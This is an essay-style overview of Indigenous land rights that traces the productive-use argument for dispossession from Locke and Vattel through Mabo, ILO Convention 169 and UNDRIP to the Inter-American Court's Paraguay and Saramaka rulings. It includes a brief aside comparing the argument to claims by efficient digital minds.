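# Indigenous land rights and free, prior and informed consent as protection against dispossession for more productive use

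## The productive-use argument and the law written against it

Indigenous land rights are the rights of Indigenous and tribal peoples in territories that they held before a state or a settler population formed around them. Treaties gave these rights little weight until the late 1980s. For some four centuries before that, colonial governments justified taking land with the productive-use argument, the claim that a state or its settlers may take land from its holders because others would produce more, or more value, from it. Ministries that license a mine or a cattle ranch on a forest people's territory still make much the same argument in terms of national development. The old texts and the recent court cases both concern when, if ever, a larger or more productive group may take a smaller group's land.

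The same question arises about digital minds, which may not exist yet but would run on computer hardware and might have interests that count morally. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest that some could be what they call super-beneficiaries, superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, humans would be holding a resource that more numerous claimants could put to better use. Defenders of settlement described Indigenous landholders in the same way.

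### Locke's acre and Vattel's wandering tribes

John Locke, in his *Second Treatise* (1689), held that God had given the world to mankind in common, and asked how anyone could come to own a piece of it without everyone else's consent. He answered that a person owns his own body and its labour, so whatever he takes out of nature by working on it becomes his, at least where he leaves "enough, and as good" for others. Locke applied this rule first to acorns and deer, so that the Indian who kills a deer owns it, and then to land. He argued that a man owns as much land as he tills, plants, improves and can use the product of. If he lets the crop rot, the land counts as waste again, even if he has fenced it, and someone else may take it.

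Locke also argued that enclosure raises yield. He estimated that an enclosed and cultivated acre produces ten times as much as an equally rich acre held in common, then immediately raised the ratio to nearer a hundred. He reasoned that a man who lives off ten enclosed acres instead of a hundred wild ones in effect gives ninety acres to mankind. He doubted that a thousand acres of American woods would support their inhabitants as well as ten acres of Devonshire. Elsewhere in the chapter, he valued the yearly benefit of an English wheat acre at five pounds and that of a similar American acre at perhaps less than a penny. He cited no measurements for any of these figures.

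Locke used the yield claim more narrowly in the chapter than its later users did. He held that labour creates title, and he used the yield figures to answer people who complain that the encloser has left them worse off. If the figures are right, he has not. Justifying the taking of land that people already live on requires a further premise, that the land belongs to nobody. Locke supplied it by description, writing of "vacant places of America" and of uncultivated waste. John Winthrop, a founder of the Massachusetts Bay colony, had already made enclosure and manuring the tests of ownership in 1629, as Bishop notes in *Locke's Theory of Original Appropriation and the Right of Settlement* (1997).

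The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel turned this into a rule between nations in *The Law of Nations, or the Principles of the Law of Nature* (1758). He argued that a nation may settle part of a vast country whose only inhabitants are "erratic nations" too few to occupy the whole. In his view, every nation has a duty to cultivate the earth, and none may keep more land than it needs or can settle and farm. He held that wandering over a region did not amount to "true and legal possession" of it, and that the peoples of Europe, short of room at home, could lawfully move in. He supported this by arguing that if every nation had chosen to live by hunting, fishing and wild fruit, the globe could not have fed a tenth of its population at the time.

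Vattel's permission to settle Indian land had limits that his readers tended to ignore. Settlers could take only part of the country, leaving the Indians "within narrower limits". He still praised the New England Puritans and William Penn for buying their land from the Indians. He also applied the principle to European crowns, which in his view gained no claim to a coast by planting a monument there if they never settled it.

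Officials in British North America held similar ideas. *Losers weepers* (Anishinabek News, 2019) describes correspondence from 1812 to 1836 that is full of references to "cultivators of the soil" and calls unfarmed land waste. In 1830 Britain adopted a "Civilisation Policy" of confining Indigenous people to permanent settlements and teaching them to farm. The newspaper attributes these ideas to Vattel, but the vocabulary alone doesn't establish his influence, since Locke had called such land waste seventy years before Vattel.

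### A modern defence, and the replies

Tom Flanagan, of the University of Calgary, has done more than any other recent scholar to keep the argument under discussion. In *The Agricultural Argument and Original Appropriation*, Flanagan (1989) judged the reasoning of Winthrop, Locke and Vattel formally consistent with natural rights, because it gives Indians and Europeans an equal right to appropriate unowned land. He conceded that it fitted only a small portion of the land that Europeans actually acquired, and said that the question of sovereignty needed more work.

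Flanagan's book *First Nations? Second Thoughts* (2000) went further. It listed marks of civilisation, including cities, farming and a centralised state, and placed Europe several thousand years ahead of Aboriginal North America. Flanagan concluded that colonisation was both inevitable and justifiable. Methot's scathing review, *First Nations?* (2000), quotes both adjectives but omits the important condition he attached to the second. Arihwakehte, Sehgal and Hussein, who are no less critical of Flanagan, quote the whole sentence, which calls colonisation justifiable "if we accept the philosophical analysis" of Locke and Vattel.

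One reply accepts Locke's test but argues that the land was already in use. Iroquoian peoples farmed, and Bishop observes that Native agriculture at contact was far more extensive than Europeans realised; Locke nowhere acknowledged it. Hunters also managed land. Liberty Fund's *Demsetz and Property Rights* describes families who divided a hunting territory into quarters, hunted a different quarter each year and kept a central tract in reserve. (The economist Harold Demsetz linked such family territories to the fur trade, so they may be weak evidence of how land was held before Europeans came.) Scholars dispute how much care hunting peoples took of their grounds, but on Bishop's reading any degree of care would satisfy Locke. This is a problem for Locke because it implies that Native Americans already owned the continent.

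This reply is sound, but it still makes a people's title depend on how productive they look to outsiders. Even peoples who farmed well were dispossessed. The Cherokee had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper when the United States drove them out of Georgia and the neighbouring states in the 1830s.

The productive-use argument also has trouble with Locke's own proviso, that settlement is harmless while enough and as good land remains for everyone else. Thomas Jefferson expected the land of the Louisiana Purchase of 1803 to last a thousand generations of family farmers. John Q (2016), in *Against Locke*, points out that the United States had expanded beyond the Purchase's boundaries in less than one generation. A justification that depends on abundant land no longer holds once land is scarce, yet settlers did not then give the land back.

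The more basic reply is that higher output does not transfer title, even where the figures are right. A farmer who could double the yield of his neighbour's field does not own it as a result. Locke agreed in the case of England. He wrote that nobody may enclose an English common without the consent of his fellow commoners, because the law of the land has left it common and it is the joint property of the parish or country. An Indigenous territory that a people holds together under its own customs closely resembles such a common. Locke avoided the comparison by confining the rule to countries with government, money and commerce, so his conclusion about America rests on a judgment about whose institutions count. Bishop reports the philosopher Nicholas Griffin's suggestion that the dispute is really about expropriation, the taking of what someone owns, and that Locke's chapter offers no theory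 of it.

The productive-use argument also depends on who measures productivity. Locke priced the American acre by what the Indian's gains from it would fetch if "valued, and sold here", meaning in England. James Tully, a historian of political thought whose criticism of Locke is discussed by Bishop, objects that arguments for appropriation without consent presuppose agreement on the goods of a commercial society. A yield test also has no natural stopping point, because a settler who justifies displacing a hunter by a tenfold gain has no grounds to object if a newcomer with a better plough displaces him.

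A more modest argument survives these replies. Most states allow compulsory purchase. For example, a government may take a house for a railway if it pays the owner. A defender of productive use can therefore accept that the holders have title and still argue that the public benefit outweighs it. Modern courts mostly hear the argument in this form.

### From terra nullius to Convention 169

The older form of the argument was called terra nullius, land belonging to no one, which a state could acquire by occupying it. In 1975 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave the General Assembly an advisory opinion on Western Sahara, which Spain had colonised from 1884. The judges found unanimously that the territory had not been terra nullius. Its people were largely nomads, but they had a social and political organisation and chiefs competent to represent them, and states of that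 period did not treat the land of such peoples as ownerless. Social and political organisation thus replaced cultivation as the test. The opinion concerned sovereignty rather than ownership of particular land. It was not binding, and within weeks Morocco was moving into the territory despite it.

Australian courts had long treated their continent as practically unoccupied when Britain claimed it. The High Court, Australia's highest court, abandoned that view by six votes to one in Mabo v Queensland (No 2), decided in 1992. Eddie Mabo and other Meriam people of the Torres Strait had brought the case. Justice Gerard Brennan, who wrote the leading judgment, traced to Vattel the idea that Europeans could claim inhabited land if its inhabitants left it uncultivated, and he refused to keep basing Australian law on it. He reasoned that Britain's acquisition of sovereignty did not wipe out existing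 ownership. The court recognised native title, meaning rights in land that arise from traditional law and custom. The Meriam were gardeners and might have passed Locke's test, but Brennan did not require them to.

Under Mabo, the Crown could still extinguish native title by a valid act inconsistent with it, such as granting the land to someone else, and a majority of the judges held that the holders had no right to compensation at common law. Protection had to come from statute, in particular the Racial Discrimination Act 1975.

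Treaty law changed in a similar way over about thirty years. In 1957 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, adopted Convention 107, which recognised Indigenous ownership of traditionally occupied land but aimed to progressively integrate Indigenous populations into national life. Article 12 barred governments from removing them without their free consent, with exceptions that included "the interest of national economic development". The treaty meant to protect them therefore allowed the productive-use argument as a ground for removal. In 1989 the ILO replaced Convention 107 with Convention 169, whose preamble rejects the assimilationist aims of the earlier standards.

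### What the two main instruments require

Convention 169 is based on consultation. Governments must inform indigenous peoples, listen to them and seek their agreement in good faith, but this duty does not by itself give those peoples the final decision. Article 6 requires governments to consult a people through its representative institutions whenever they consider laws or administrative measures that may affect it directly, with the aim of reaching agreement or consent. Article 7 gives the peoples a right to decide their own development priorities and to control that development "to the extent possible".

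The land provisions begin with Article 13, which requires governments to respect the collective aspects of a people's relationship with its territory. Article 14 directly contradicts Vattel. It requires states to recognise a people's ownership and possession of the lands it traditionally occupies, and to protect its access to lands it shares with others for subsistence, with particular attention to nomads and shifting cultivators.

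Protection is weaker for minerals. Where the state owns what lies underground, as it does in much of the world, Article 15 requires it to consult the people before it permits exploration or extraction. They should share in the benefits wherever possible and receive fair compensation for damage. Article 16 drops the old exception for economic development and allows relocation only as an exceptional measure and with free and informed consent. If the government cannot get that consent, however, it may still relocate them under procedures laid down in national law, with a public inquiry where appropriate. They may return once the reason for the move has ended. If return is impossible, they are to receive land of at least equal quality and legal status, or money if they prefer it.

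The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (UNDRIP) goes further on almost every point. Its central safeguard is free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), which a people gives through its own institutions, without coercion, with adequate information and before the decision is made. Article 3 recognises a right to self-determination. Article 8 obliges states to prevent and redress any action with the aim or effect of dispossessing Indigenous peoples of their lands. Article 10 rules out relocation without FPIC and, unlike the ILO convention, has no fallback procedure. Articles 19 and 32 require states to consult in order to obtain FPIC before they adopt measures affecting a people or approve projects on its land. Whether "in order to obtain" gives the people a right to refuse remains in dispute.

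Articles 25 to 28 affirm a people's spiritual relationship with its territory and its right to own, use, develop and control the lands it possesses through traditional ownership or use. They also call for a fair and independent process to decide land claims. For land taken without FPIC, Article 28 puts restitution (return of the land) first and just compensation second.

Article 46 protects the territorial integrity of states and permits restrictions on the Declaration's rights if they have a basis in law, do not discriminate, and are strictly necessary to secure the rights of others or to meet the most compelling requirements of a democratic society. This is a strict form of proportionality, the test of whether a restriction serves a legitimate aim, is necessary for it, and burdens the right-holder no more than the aim justifies. Restrictions can still be defended under Article 46 by claiming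 a greater public benefit.

The General Assembly adopted UNDRIP on 13 September 2007 by 143 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The four votes against came from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, all settler states with a great deal of land in question. They objected mainly to the land articles and to any reading of FPIC as a veto. New Zealand's delegate complained that Article 26 could cover the entire country. Australia endorsed the declaration in 2009 and the other three did so in 2010, though with reservations. The United States said it understood FPIC to call for meaningful consultation with tribal leaders, but not necessarily their agreement.

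UNDRIP is a General Assembly declaration, not a treaty, so nobody can win a case on it alone unless national law has incorporated it. Courts use it to interpret rules that are already binding, and in 2021 Canada's parliament passed an act committing the federal government to bring its laws into line with it. Convention 169 is a binding treaty, but only about two dozen states have ratified it, many of them in Latin America. None of the four states that opposed UNDRIP has ratified the Convention. Both instruments cover only peoples who count as Indigenous or, under the Convention, tribal, and who qualifies is contested.

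### Who decides, and with what force

Neither instrument has its own court. The ILO's supervisory bodies comment on how states apply Convention 169, but litigants mostly take their claims elsewhere.

National courts have the most direct power. A supreme court can quash a mining licence or declare title, and officials who ignore it are breaking their own country's law. But the court's power depends on national law, which a legislature can often change.

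The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of eighteen independent experts, monitors compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Individuals can complain to it if their state has accepted its complaints procedure. The Covenant contains no right to property, so land claims usually reach the Committee through Article 27, which protects the right of members of minorities to enjoy their culture. The Committee's decisions, called views, are not binding in the way court judgments are, but it expects states to carry them out in good faith.

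The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights hears complaints under the African Charter and issues recommendations. The African Court issues binding judgments against states that have ratified the protocol creating it. Individuals can go to the Court directly only if their state has made a separate declaration allowing this; otherwise a case generally has to come through the Commission. The Charter guarantees the right to property but lets governments encroach on it for public need or in the general interest of the community.

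The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has developed the fullest case law. About twenty Latin American and Caribbean states accept its jurisdiction, but Canada and the United States do not. The Inter-American Commission and states can bring cases to the Court. Its judgments are final and binding, and it keeps a case open while it checks whether the state has complied. Article 21 of the American Convention on Human Rights protects property but allows the law to subordinate its use "to the interest of society". In 2001, in a case the Awas Tingni community brought against Nicaragua over a logging concession, the Court held that Article 21 also protects communal property, which a community owns as a group under its own customs. Because the same article protects Indigenous territory and allows limits in the interest of society, the Court had to decide how much weight to give a productive farm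 or mine against the rights of the people whose land it stood on.

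## Yakye Axa and Sawhoyamaxa v. Paraguay: returning land that is being farmed

Paraguay made the productive-use argument almost openly before the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. The Enxet are a hunting and gathering people of the Chaco, the dry plain west of the Paraguay River. Two of their communities asked for land that companies were running as cattle ranches. Officials accepted that the land lay within the communities' traditional territory, but would not force the owners to give it up while they were using it productively. The court ruled for the Yakye Axa in *Case of the Yakye Axa Indigenous Community v. Paraguay* (2005) and for the Sawhoyamaxa in March 2006.

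### From hunting ground to ranch

Paraguay came out of the War of the Triple Alliance (1864–1870) defeated and in debt. Towards the end of the century, British businessmen bought vast stretches of the Chaco through the London Stock Exchange. Everyone living there was Indigenous, and nobody told them about the sales. Anglican missionaries followed, and in 1901 the South American Missionary Society opened the area's first cattle ranch to convert and "pacify" the inhabitants and ease them into ranch work.

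The Enxet had moved with the seasons between places with water, game and fruit, until ranching gradually ended this way of life. Ranchers hired them as labourers, and many continued to hunt between spells of paid work, but the ranchers kept dividing and fencing the land. By the early 1940s the ranchers had fenced the last of the hunting grounds.

Yakye Axa men worked for little or no pay on Loma Verde, the ranch that the community later claimed, and Paraguayan workers there sexually exploited the women. In 1986 the community moved to El Estribo, a 25,000-hectare estate that the Anglican Church had bought for Indigenous settlement. The estate was far away in a different part of the Chaco, and more than 3,000 people had to share it. Crops yielded little, there was no game, and many of the children and old people died from lack of food and water. In 1993 the community decided to claim its land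 back, and in 1996 part of it camped beside a highway, facing Loma Verde's barbed wire. The families could not farm the roadside because it was part of the public road, and the ranch barred them from hunting or collecting water and firewood inside the fence.

Most of the Sawhoyamaxa, about 400 people, ended up beside the same highway. Ranch owners had put pressure on them after learning of their claim, and many left. They drank from ponds that animals also used. The Inter-American Commission listed thirty-one deaths in the community between 1991 and 2003. At least twenty of the dead were children, and the most common causes were pneumonia, intestinal infection and tetanus. Paraguay's president declared an emergency in both communities in 1999, but food and medical visits remained sporadic. The Court later held Paraguay responsible for some of the deaths.

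### A claim that fails if the rancher is efficient

Paraguay's 1992 constitution recognises Indigenous peoples as older than the state and promises them communal land free of charge, and the country had adopted Convention 169 into its own law. But land claims went to the Institute of Rural Welfare, an agrarian agency working under a 1963 land reform statute. The statute allowed the state to expropriate land that its owner was not using rationally. If a rancher proved rational use and refused to sell, the agency could do nothing more for the community.

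The results were sometimes absurd. In July 1998 the agency's lawyers advised that Loma Verde was the traditional habitat of the Yakye Axa, and that an Indigenous right to land was older than private property and had to prevail over it. But in the same opinion they concluded that the agency could not request expropriation, because the ranch was under rational use. In December they told the Sawhoyamaxa that the agency had no power to "sacrifice an ECONOMIC UNIT". The statute may have allowed more than the lawyers thought, because by then its list of land open to expropriation also included land needed for Indigenous settlements.

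The Sawhoyamaxa had tried to meet the test of rational use. When they first asked for 8,000 hectares, in August 1991, their leaders described the area as traditional hunting grounds and said nobody was using it productively. A cattle company drawn into the proceedings replied that the claim was "ridiculous and absurd" and would damage a growing business. Meanwhile, ranchers were clearing forest on the claimed land for pasture, about 2,000 hectares by one expert's rough estimate. The test gives owners a good reason to clear disputed land, because each new pasture strengthens their defence.

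Congress could still expropriate a particular ranch by passing a law. A bill to expropriate land for the Sawhoyamaxa failed in the Senate in November 2000. In January 2002 the president proposed one for the Yakye Axa, and the Senate rejected it in June against the advice of its own agrarian committee. Paraguay told the Court that legislators had considered productivity because the country needed all its available resources for development. It argued that the nation gained more from leaving the ranches in place, rather than that the Chaco had no owner.

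The Court first condemned the procedure. The Yakye Axa had waited more than eleven years for an answer and the Sawhoyamaxa thirteen, while the agrarian agency and the Indigenous affairs institute sent the files back and forth. The more serious fault was that officials asked whether the owner was using the land but never what it meant to the claimants. If he was using it, the outcome depended on whether he was willing to sell.

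### Weighing one owner against another

In Yakye Axa the Inter-American Court of Human Rights began from the premise that both sides held property under Article 21 of the American Convention, the rancher individually and the community as a group. Where the two cannot both have the land, the state must restrict one right, and it has to justify whichever restriction it chooses. The Court set four conditions:

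- **Legality.** The restriction must have a basis in law.
- **Necessity.** It must answer an imperative public interest. Showing that it is useful or timely is not enough.
- **Proportionality.** It must fit its objective closely and interfere with the right as little as possible.
- **Legitimate aim.** It must pursue a collective goal proper to a democratic society, and one important enough to clearly outweigh full enjoyment of the right.

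The test applies both to expropriating the ranch, which restricts the rancher's property, and to leaving it alone, which restricts the community's property. Paraguay had treated leaving it alone as the status quo rather than as a restriction.

The Court also indicated how the weighing was likely to go. A community that loses its territory may lose the means to survive as an organised people and to pass on its culture, so a refusal endangers rights other than property. A rancher's loss may be necessary to preserve cultural identities in a plural society, and it can be proportionate if the state pays him fair compensation. The comparison therefore turns on what money can replace. Yakye Axa's own history supports the Court here, since 25,000 hectares at El Estribo had not replaced Loma Verde. (El Estribo was also crowded and dry, so it doesn't prove that no other land could have served.)

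Even so, the Court refused to rule that communities must always prevail. States must decide case by case, and they may have concrete and justified reasons for not returning a particular territory. The Court had an institutional reason for this restraint as well as a moral one. It explained in Sawhoyamaxa that it can decide whether the state has respected the community's rights, but only Paraguay's authorities can settle a title dispute between private parties. In each case it gave Paraguay three years to hand over the traditional land and, because the land was privately owned, to consider buying or expropriating it. Paraguay missed both deadlines.

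If a state cannot return the land, it must provide one of the substitutes in Convention 169, equivalent land or money. The Court added that the state must reach a consensus with the people on the substitute, through their own procedures for consultation and decision. In 2003 Paraguay's Senate voted to grant the Yakye Axa and another community some land belonging to the defence ministry, but the Yakye Axa leaders turned it down because nobody had consulted them. Paraguay blamed the community's lawyers, saying they had insisted on 18,000 hectares of Loma Verde when the community would have accepted less. The Court found that there had been no agreement.

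This gives a community a veto over the substitute, but not over the state's finding that return is impossible, which the state must defend with reasons. The veto does not shorten the wait, so a community that rejects an unsuitable offer keeps its claim but may have to go on living beside the road.

### Paraguay's three defences

In Sawhoyamaxa, Paraguay defended its refusal to return the land by arguing that the land had long passed between registered private owners, that the current owner was exploiting it properly, and that an investment treaty with Germany protected that owner.

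The Court answered that private title is not in itself an objective and reasoned ground for rejecting a claim. If it were, a community could recover its land only when the current holder was willing to sell, and would otherwise have to accept other land or money. The right to restitution would then mean very little, because lost land usually belongs to someone else by the time a community claims it.

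The judges applied the same reasoning to productivity. Paraguay's position implied that a community could never reclaim land in full production. The Court called this argument insufficient because it rested only on output and agrarian law and left out what is distinctive about Indigenous peoples.

In that holding, the Court rejected the productive-use argument as a complete defence, which is how Paraguay had used it. A government can still argue that a ranch's food, jobs or exports serve the public, but it must weigh them against the community's interest and meet the standard of imperative need from Yakye Axa. Paraguay did not try to do this, and the community's lawyers pointed out that it had not even claimed an imperative public interest in these particular ranches. The judgments therefore leave open how the Court would treat a far larger gain, for example from farmland that a country needed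 to feed its people. They do establish that higher output alone is not enough, and that the state must make the case for any greater public need.

Paraguay's weakest defence was its investment treaty with Germany. The Court had not received a copy, but by Paraguay's own description the treaty did not forbid restitution, because it allowed a government to expropriate an investment for a public purpose, which could include returning Indigenous land. The Court added that states must apply commercial treaties consistently with the American Convention, which gives rights to human beings and does not depend on reciprocity between states. An investment treaty may well make restitution more expensive, since a foreign owner can press for full compensation.

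### How long a lost territory remains claimable

Paraguay had also argued in Yakye Axa that an ancestral right to land requires possession of it, and that people do not acquire ownership by showing that their ancestors once occupied a region. Under such a rule, fencing people out of their land would be enough to defeat their claim to it.

The Court rejected it in Sawhoyamaxa, holding that traditional possession has the same effect as full title granted by the state, and that a people who lose possession against their will keep their property right even without a deed. If the land has lawfully passed to third parties in good faith, however, the people are entitled either to get it back or to obtain other land of equal extent and quality. The Court placed the Sawhoyamaxa in this group. A good-faith purchase therefore does not extinguish the claim, though it allows the state to satisfy the claim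 with other land.

The Court set no limitation period in years. The right lasts as long as the people's distinctive relationship with the land. Evidence of that relationship can include spiritual or ceremonial ties, scattered cultivation, seasonal hunting and gathering, or other customary use. If violence, threats or similar obstacles keep a people from these activities, their right survives until the obstacles are gone. The Sawhoyamaxa still took their drinking water from the claimed land, and the Court found that their right had not lapsed.

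This rule gives no advantage to an owner who keeps the claimants out and waits, as an ordinary limitation period might. It also requires a continuing relationship with the land, not just descent, so it would not reopen every conquest in history. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron has argued that even a sound claim to stolen land can lapse as circumstances change, but the Court considered only changes in the claimants' relationship with the land. Awkwardly, people who adapt to dispossession by building a life elsewhere may weaken their claim, while those who stay near the land preserve it.

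### A nature reserve on claimed land

Four years later, in *Case of the Xákmok Kásek Indigenous Community v. Paraguay* (2010), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights dealt with a claim where the competing land use was conservation. Another Chaco community had been seeking about 10,700 hectares of a cattle ranch since 1990. In January 2008 Paraguay's president declared part of the ranch a privately owned nature reserve, without anyone consulting the community. Roughly 4,200 hectares of the reserve lay inside the claim. The new status prohibited hunting, fishing and gathering there and added another obstacle to expropriation.

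The Court ordered Paraguay to return the land and to ensure that the decree did not prevent this. Agrarian officials had earlier protected ranchers because they worked their land, while the decree protected a rancher who left part of his land unused. Both purposes are respectable, but in each case the state decided how the land should be used without giving proper weight to a claim it had already received.

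### The case for the present owner

The rancher has a serious complaint. He or his company bought the land from its registered owner through a state-run system, with a chain of title going back to the nineteenth-century sales, and took nothing from the Enxet. Relying on that title, he then put up fences, sowed pasture, borrowed money and hired people. If a claim can defeat the title a century later, every buyer and lender in the region has to allow for the risk, which is hard to price because there is no fixed time limit. He also was not a party to the case. Proceedings before the Court were between the community and the Commission on one side and the state on the other, so he had to rely on a government that was itself accused of wrongdoing to argue for him.

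Compensation addresses much of this. The American Convention forbids a state to take property without just compensation, so the public, rather than the current owner, bears the cost of undoing the old sales. The owner's reliance on his title also has limits, because the state could always expropriate the land in the public interest, whether for a road or for a community. He could reasonably expect payment, but not permanent immunity from expropriation. The Court said little about what fair payment would include, and the price of bare land would be poor compensation for someone who had spent thirty years building up a ranch.

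Good faith is harder to assess, because the Court never defined it. Many legal systems protect an innocent buyer against defects in title that he could not have discovered. A buyer in the Chaco could see Indigenous families living and working on the ranches, but he might not have known that they had a legal claim. The Sawhoyamaxa filed their claim in August 1991, and anyone who bought after that was buying land already in dispute. In September 1995 two companies told the agrarian agency that they had sold the land to the firms that then held it, but the Court could not establish when the transfer had taken place. It gave the holders the benefit of the doubt and did not say what a careful buyer should have checked.

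Paraguay caused some of the uncertainty. In more than a decade, officials inspected the Sawhoyamaxa land once and checked a census, but they commissioned no study to establish which parts of the wider territory belonged to this community or mattered most to it. A proper survey would have shown buyers which land was claimed.

The owner's best remaining objection is that the Sawhoyamaxa didn't need his ranch in particular. They were asking for 14,404 hectares of a traditional habitat that Indigenous affairs officials put at 250,000, so perhaps other land inside it would have served them equally well with less harm to anyone. Paraguay made a similar point against the Yakye Axa, who had a reasonable reply because they could name places all over Loma Verde and said that their ancestors' cemetery was there. The Sawhoyamaxa had less evidence of this kind. The Court noted that no report had shown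 the extent and boundaries of their lands within the larger ancestral territory. It left Paraguay to determine these, so the owner never got a full explanation of why the land had to be his.

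## Saramaka v. Suriname: conditions for mining and logging

The Saramaka of Suriname still lived on their land, unlike the Paraguayan communities, which had lost theirs and wanted it back. But the government was licensing companies to take the Saramaka's timber and gold, which it said belonged to the state. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which decided the case on 28 November 2007, had to determine how much of a territory's wealth belongs to the people living there and on what terms a state may extract it while they stay.

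### A people descended from escaped slaves

The Saramaka are one of six Maroon peoples in Suriname. Their ancestors were Africans who escaped into the forest after European colonists enslaved them and shipped them there in the seventeenth century. The Dutch crown made a treaty with the Saramaka in 1762. By the time of the case they numbered between 25,000 and 34,000, most of them in 63 communities along the Upper Suriname River.

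The Saramaka's largest loss of land came from a dam built in the 1960s, under Dutch rule, which flooded half of their territory, according to Both ENDS's *Ten years after ground-breaking ruling the Saramaka are still fighting*. The Court refused to consider the dam because the Inter-American Commission had left it out of its application.

The case concerned concessions that Suriname later issued on Saramaka land. Between 1997 and 2004 it granted at least four for logging and a number for mining, some of them to foreign companies. The loggers' poorly built bridges blocked the creeks, the main source of drinking water, and the standing water ruined farm plots. Robert Goodland, a former chief environmental adviser at the World Bank, called the work "among the worst planned, most damaging and wasteful logging possible". A district commissioner testified that officials consulted the Saramaka only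 where there were sacred sites, cemeteries or farm plots. Nobody had reported any in the logging areas, so he had thought consultation unnecessary.

Surinamese law gave the Saramaka few ways to oppose mining and logging. A 1982 decree required officials to respect tribal villages and farm plots when allocating state land, unless this was contrary to the general interest, which included any project in an approved development plan. The decree thus wrote the productive-use argument into law, because planned projects automatically prevailed over villages and farm plots. The Saramaka also could not sue as a people. When another community asked a Surinamese court to revoke a mining concession, the judge held that the community lacked legal capacity and referred it back to the minister who had issued the concession.

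### Why first occupation did not matter

Suriname denied that the Saramaka qualified for the protection that the Court had given the Enxet in Paraguay. The Court agreed that they were not indigenous to the region. It classed them as a tribal people because they had social, cultural and economic traditions distinct from those of the rest of the country, identified with an ancestral territory, and governed themselves at least partly by their own customs. Twelve matrilineal clans hold the land, and none may sell its share out of the common territory. Most Saramaka food came from the women's gardens and the men's hunting and fishing. The forest was also sacred to the Saramaka as the place where their ancestors had won their freedom.

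The judges then found that the earlier rulings had rested on a people's relationship with its territory and its need for that territory to survive, neither of which depends on having arrived first. They had already applied this reasoning in 2005 to Moiwana, another Maroon community. Under a rule that protected only first occupants, the Saramaka would have had weaker rights because slavers had abducted their ancestors.

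The ruling makes it harder to define which groups are protected. Many old farming communities have their own customs and a strong attachment to their land, and the Court set no minimum period of residence. Suriname argued that special laws for tribal peoples might discriminate against everyone else, but the Court replied that treating people differently is not necessarily discrimination when their situations differ. Suriname also argued that some Saramaka had joined modern society, and the Court replied that a people does not cease to exist because some of its members move to the capital.

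Suriname had never ratified ILO Convention 169, which gave it another possible defense, but it had ratified the two main UN human rights covenants. Their shared first article entitles peoples to dispose freely of their natural wealth and forbids depriving them of their means of subsistence. The American Convention may not be read to give less protection than other treaties that bind the same state. The Court therefore used the covenants to interpret the right to property, and reached much the same result without Convention 169.

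### Timber and gold

Suriname's constitution and its 1986 mining decree gave the state ownership of all natural resources. Head Captain Wazen Eduards told the Court that his people owned everything from the treetops down to "the very deepest place that you could go under the ground". The Court accepted neither position. It held that the right to property protects the resources that a people has traditionally used and needs for the survival, development and continuation of its way of life, because a right to the land would mean little without them.

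Timber met this test easily. The anthropologist Richard Price produced a map on which the Saramaka had made hundreds of marks showing the trees they used, including trees for canoes and palms for roofing and cooking oil. They also sold timber. Suriname stressed that some Saramaka had applied to the state for logging concessions. Captain Cesar Adjako, one of the applicants, explained that a new law barred people from selling wood without a concession in their own name. The Court treated this trade as part of the traditional economy, so the right can cover a resource even if people sell it.

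Gold did not meet the test, because the Saramaka had no tradition of using it. But the Court reasoned that any gold mine would affect waterways and other resources they depended on, so it required the same safeguards for gold as for timber. Suriname had ignored those safeguards for both.

The difference between logging and gold mining may still affect how much the Saramaka are paid. Loggers take timber that belongs to the Saramaka, while gold miners damage their rivers to reach a mineral that the Court did not award to them. The Court based their share of the proceeds on the right to compensation for losing the use of their land and essential resources, which suggests that a share in a gold mine compensates them for the damage, not for the gold. Those sums could be very different where a deposit is worth far more than the land above it. The rule also makes a people's wealth depend on its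 past, since it has no property in a mineral that its ancestors never used, even though the state can own the mineral without any history of using it.

### The restriction test and its safeguards

The Court acknowledged that almost any concession will affect something the people need, since logging drives away game and mining can spoil the water they fish in. Combined with its reasoning about gold, this could have led the Court to forbid extraction altogether. But it declined to read the right to property as a ban on every concession, because Article 21 allows limits in the interest of society.

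The Inter-American Court kept the four conditions from Yakye Axa for restricting property rights, including necessity and proportionality. For Indigenous and tribal land, it added a fifth condition that the restriction must not deny the group's survival as a people. To make sure a concession meets this fifth condition, the state must provide three safeguards.

The first condition is effective participation. The state must consult the people in good faith, through their own methods of decision-making and with the aim of reaching agreement. It must begin early in the planning, while they still have time to discuss the plan among themselves, and it must tell them about environmental and health risks. The duty to consult applies to any plan that may affect the territory, so the commissioner's practice of checking for cemeteries was clearly inadequate.

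The second safeguard is a reasonable share of the benefits, though the Court set no percentage. The Court extended the duty to pay just compensation to cases where the owner keeps the land but loses normal use of it.

The third is an environmental and social impact assessment, which independent and technically capable bodies must carry out under state supervision before the state issues a concession. The Court later added that an assessment should cover the cumulative effects of existing and proposed projects. Otherwise, a government could approve ten concessions one at a time, each tolerable on its own, that together would destroy the forest.

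### When the state needs consent

The Court held that Suriname must obtain the Saramaka's free, prior and informed consent, as well as consult them, for large-scale projects with a major impact. It relied partly on the UN special rapporteur on Indigenous peoples, who had warned that large projects often bring eviction, pollution and social breakdown that their promoters fail to foresee. It also quoted UNDRIP, which Suriname had voted for two months earlier. The order refers to a right "to give or withhold" consent, so the Saramaka appear to have a right to refuse these projects, although it is disputed whether FPIC generally includes a right to refuse.

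It is hard to tell which projects are large enough to require consent. In one paragraph the Court required consent for projects with a major impact within Saramaka territory. A few paragraphs later it referred to a profound impact on property rights over a large part of the territory, and in 2008 to large-scale plans that could affect the integrity of the people's land and resources. A mine that ruined a single valley might need consent under the first and third wordings but not under the second. The Court gave no figure for area, output or number of people affected. In practice, the government that wants the project first decides whether it is large enough, and the people have to challenge that decision afterwards.

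The Court also ordered Suriname to mark out the Saramaka's territory and grant them collective title within three years. Until it did so, Suriname needed their FPIC for anything that affected the existence, value, use or enjoyment of the land, whatever the size of the project. A government that wants to license small mines therefore has a good reason to finish the titling, because afterwards it will often need only to consult. This incentive works only if the government obeys the interim rule, and Both ENDS reported that little had come of the judgment after ten years.

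### What "survival" means, and who decides who benefits

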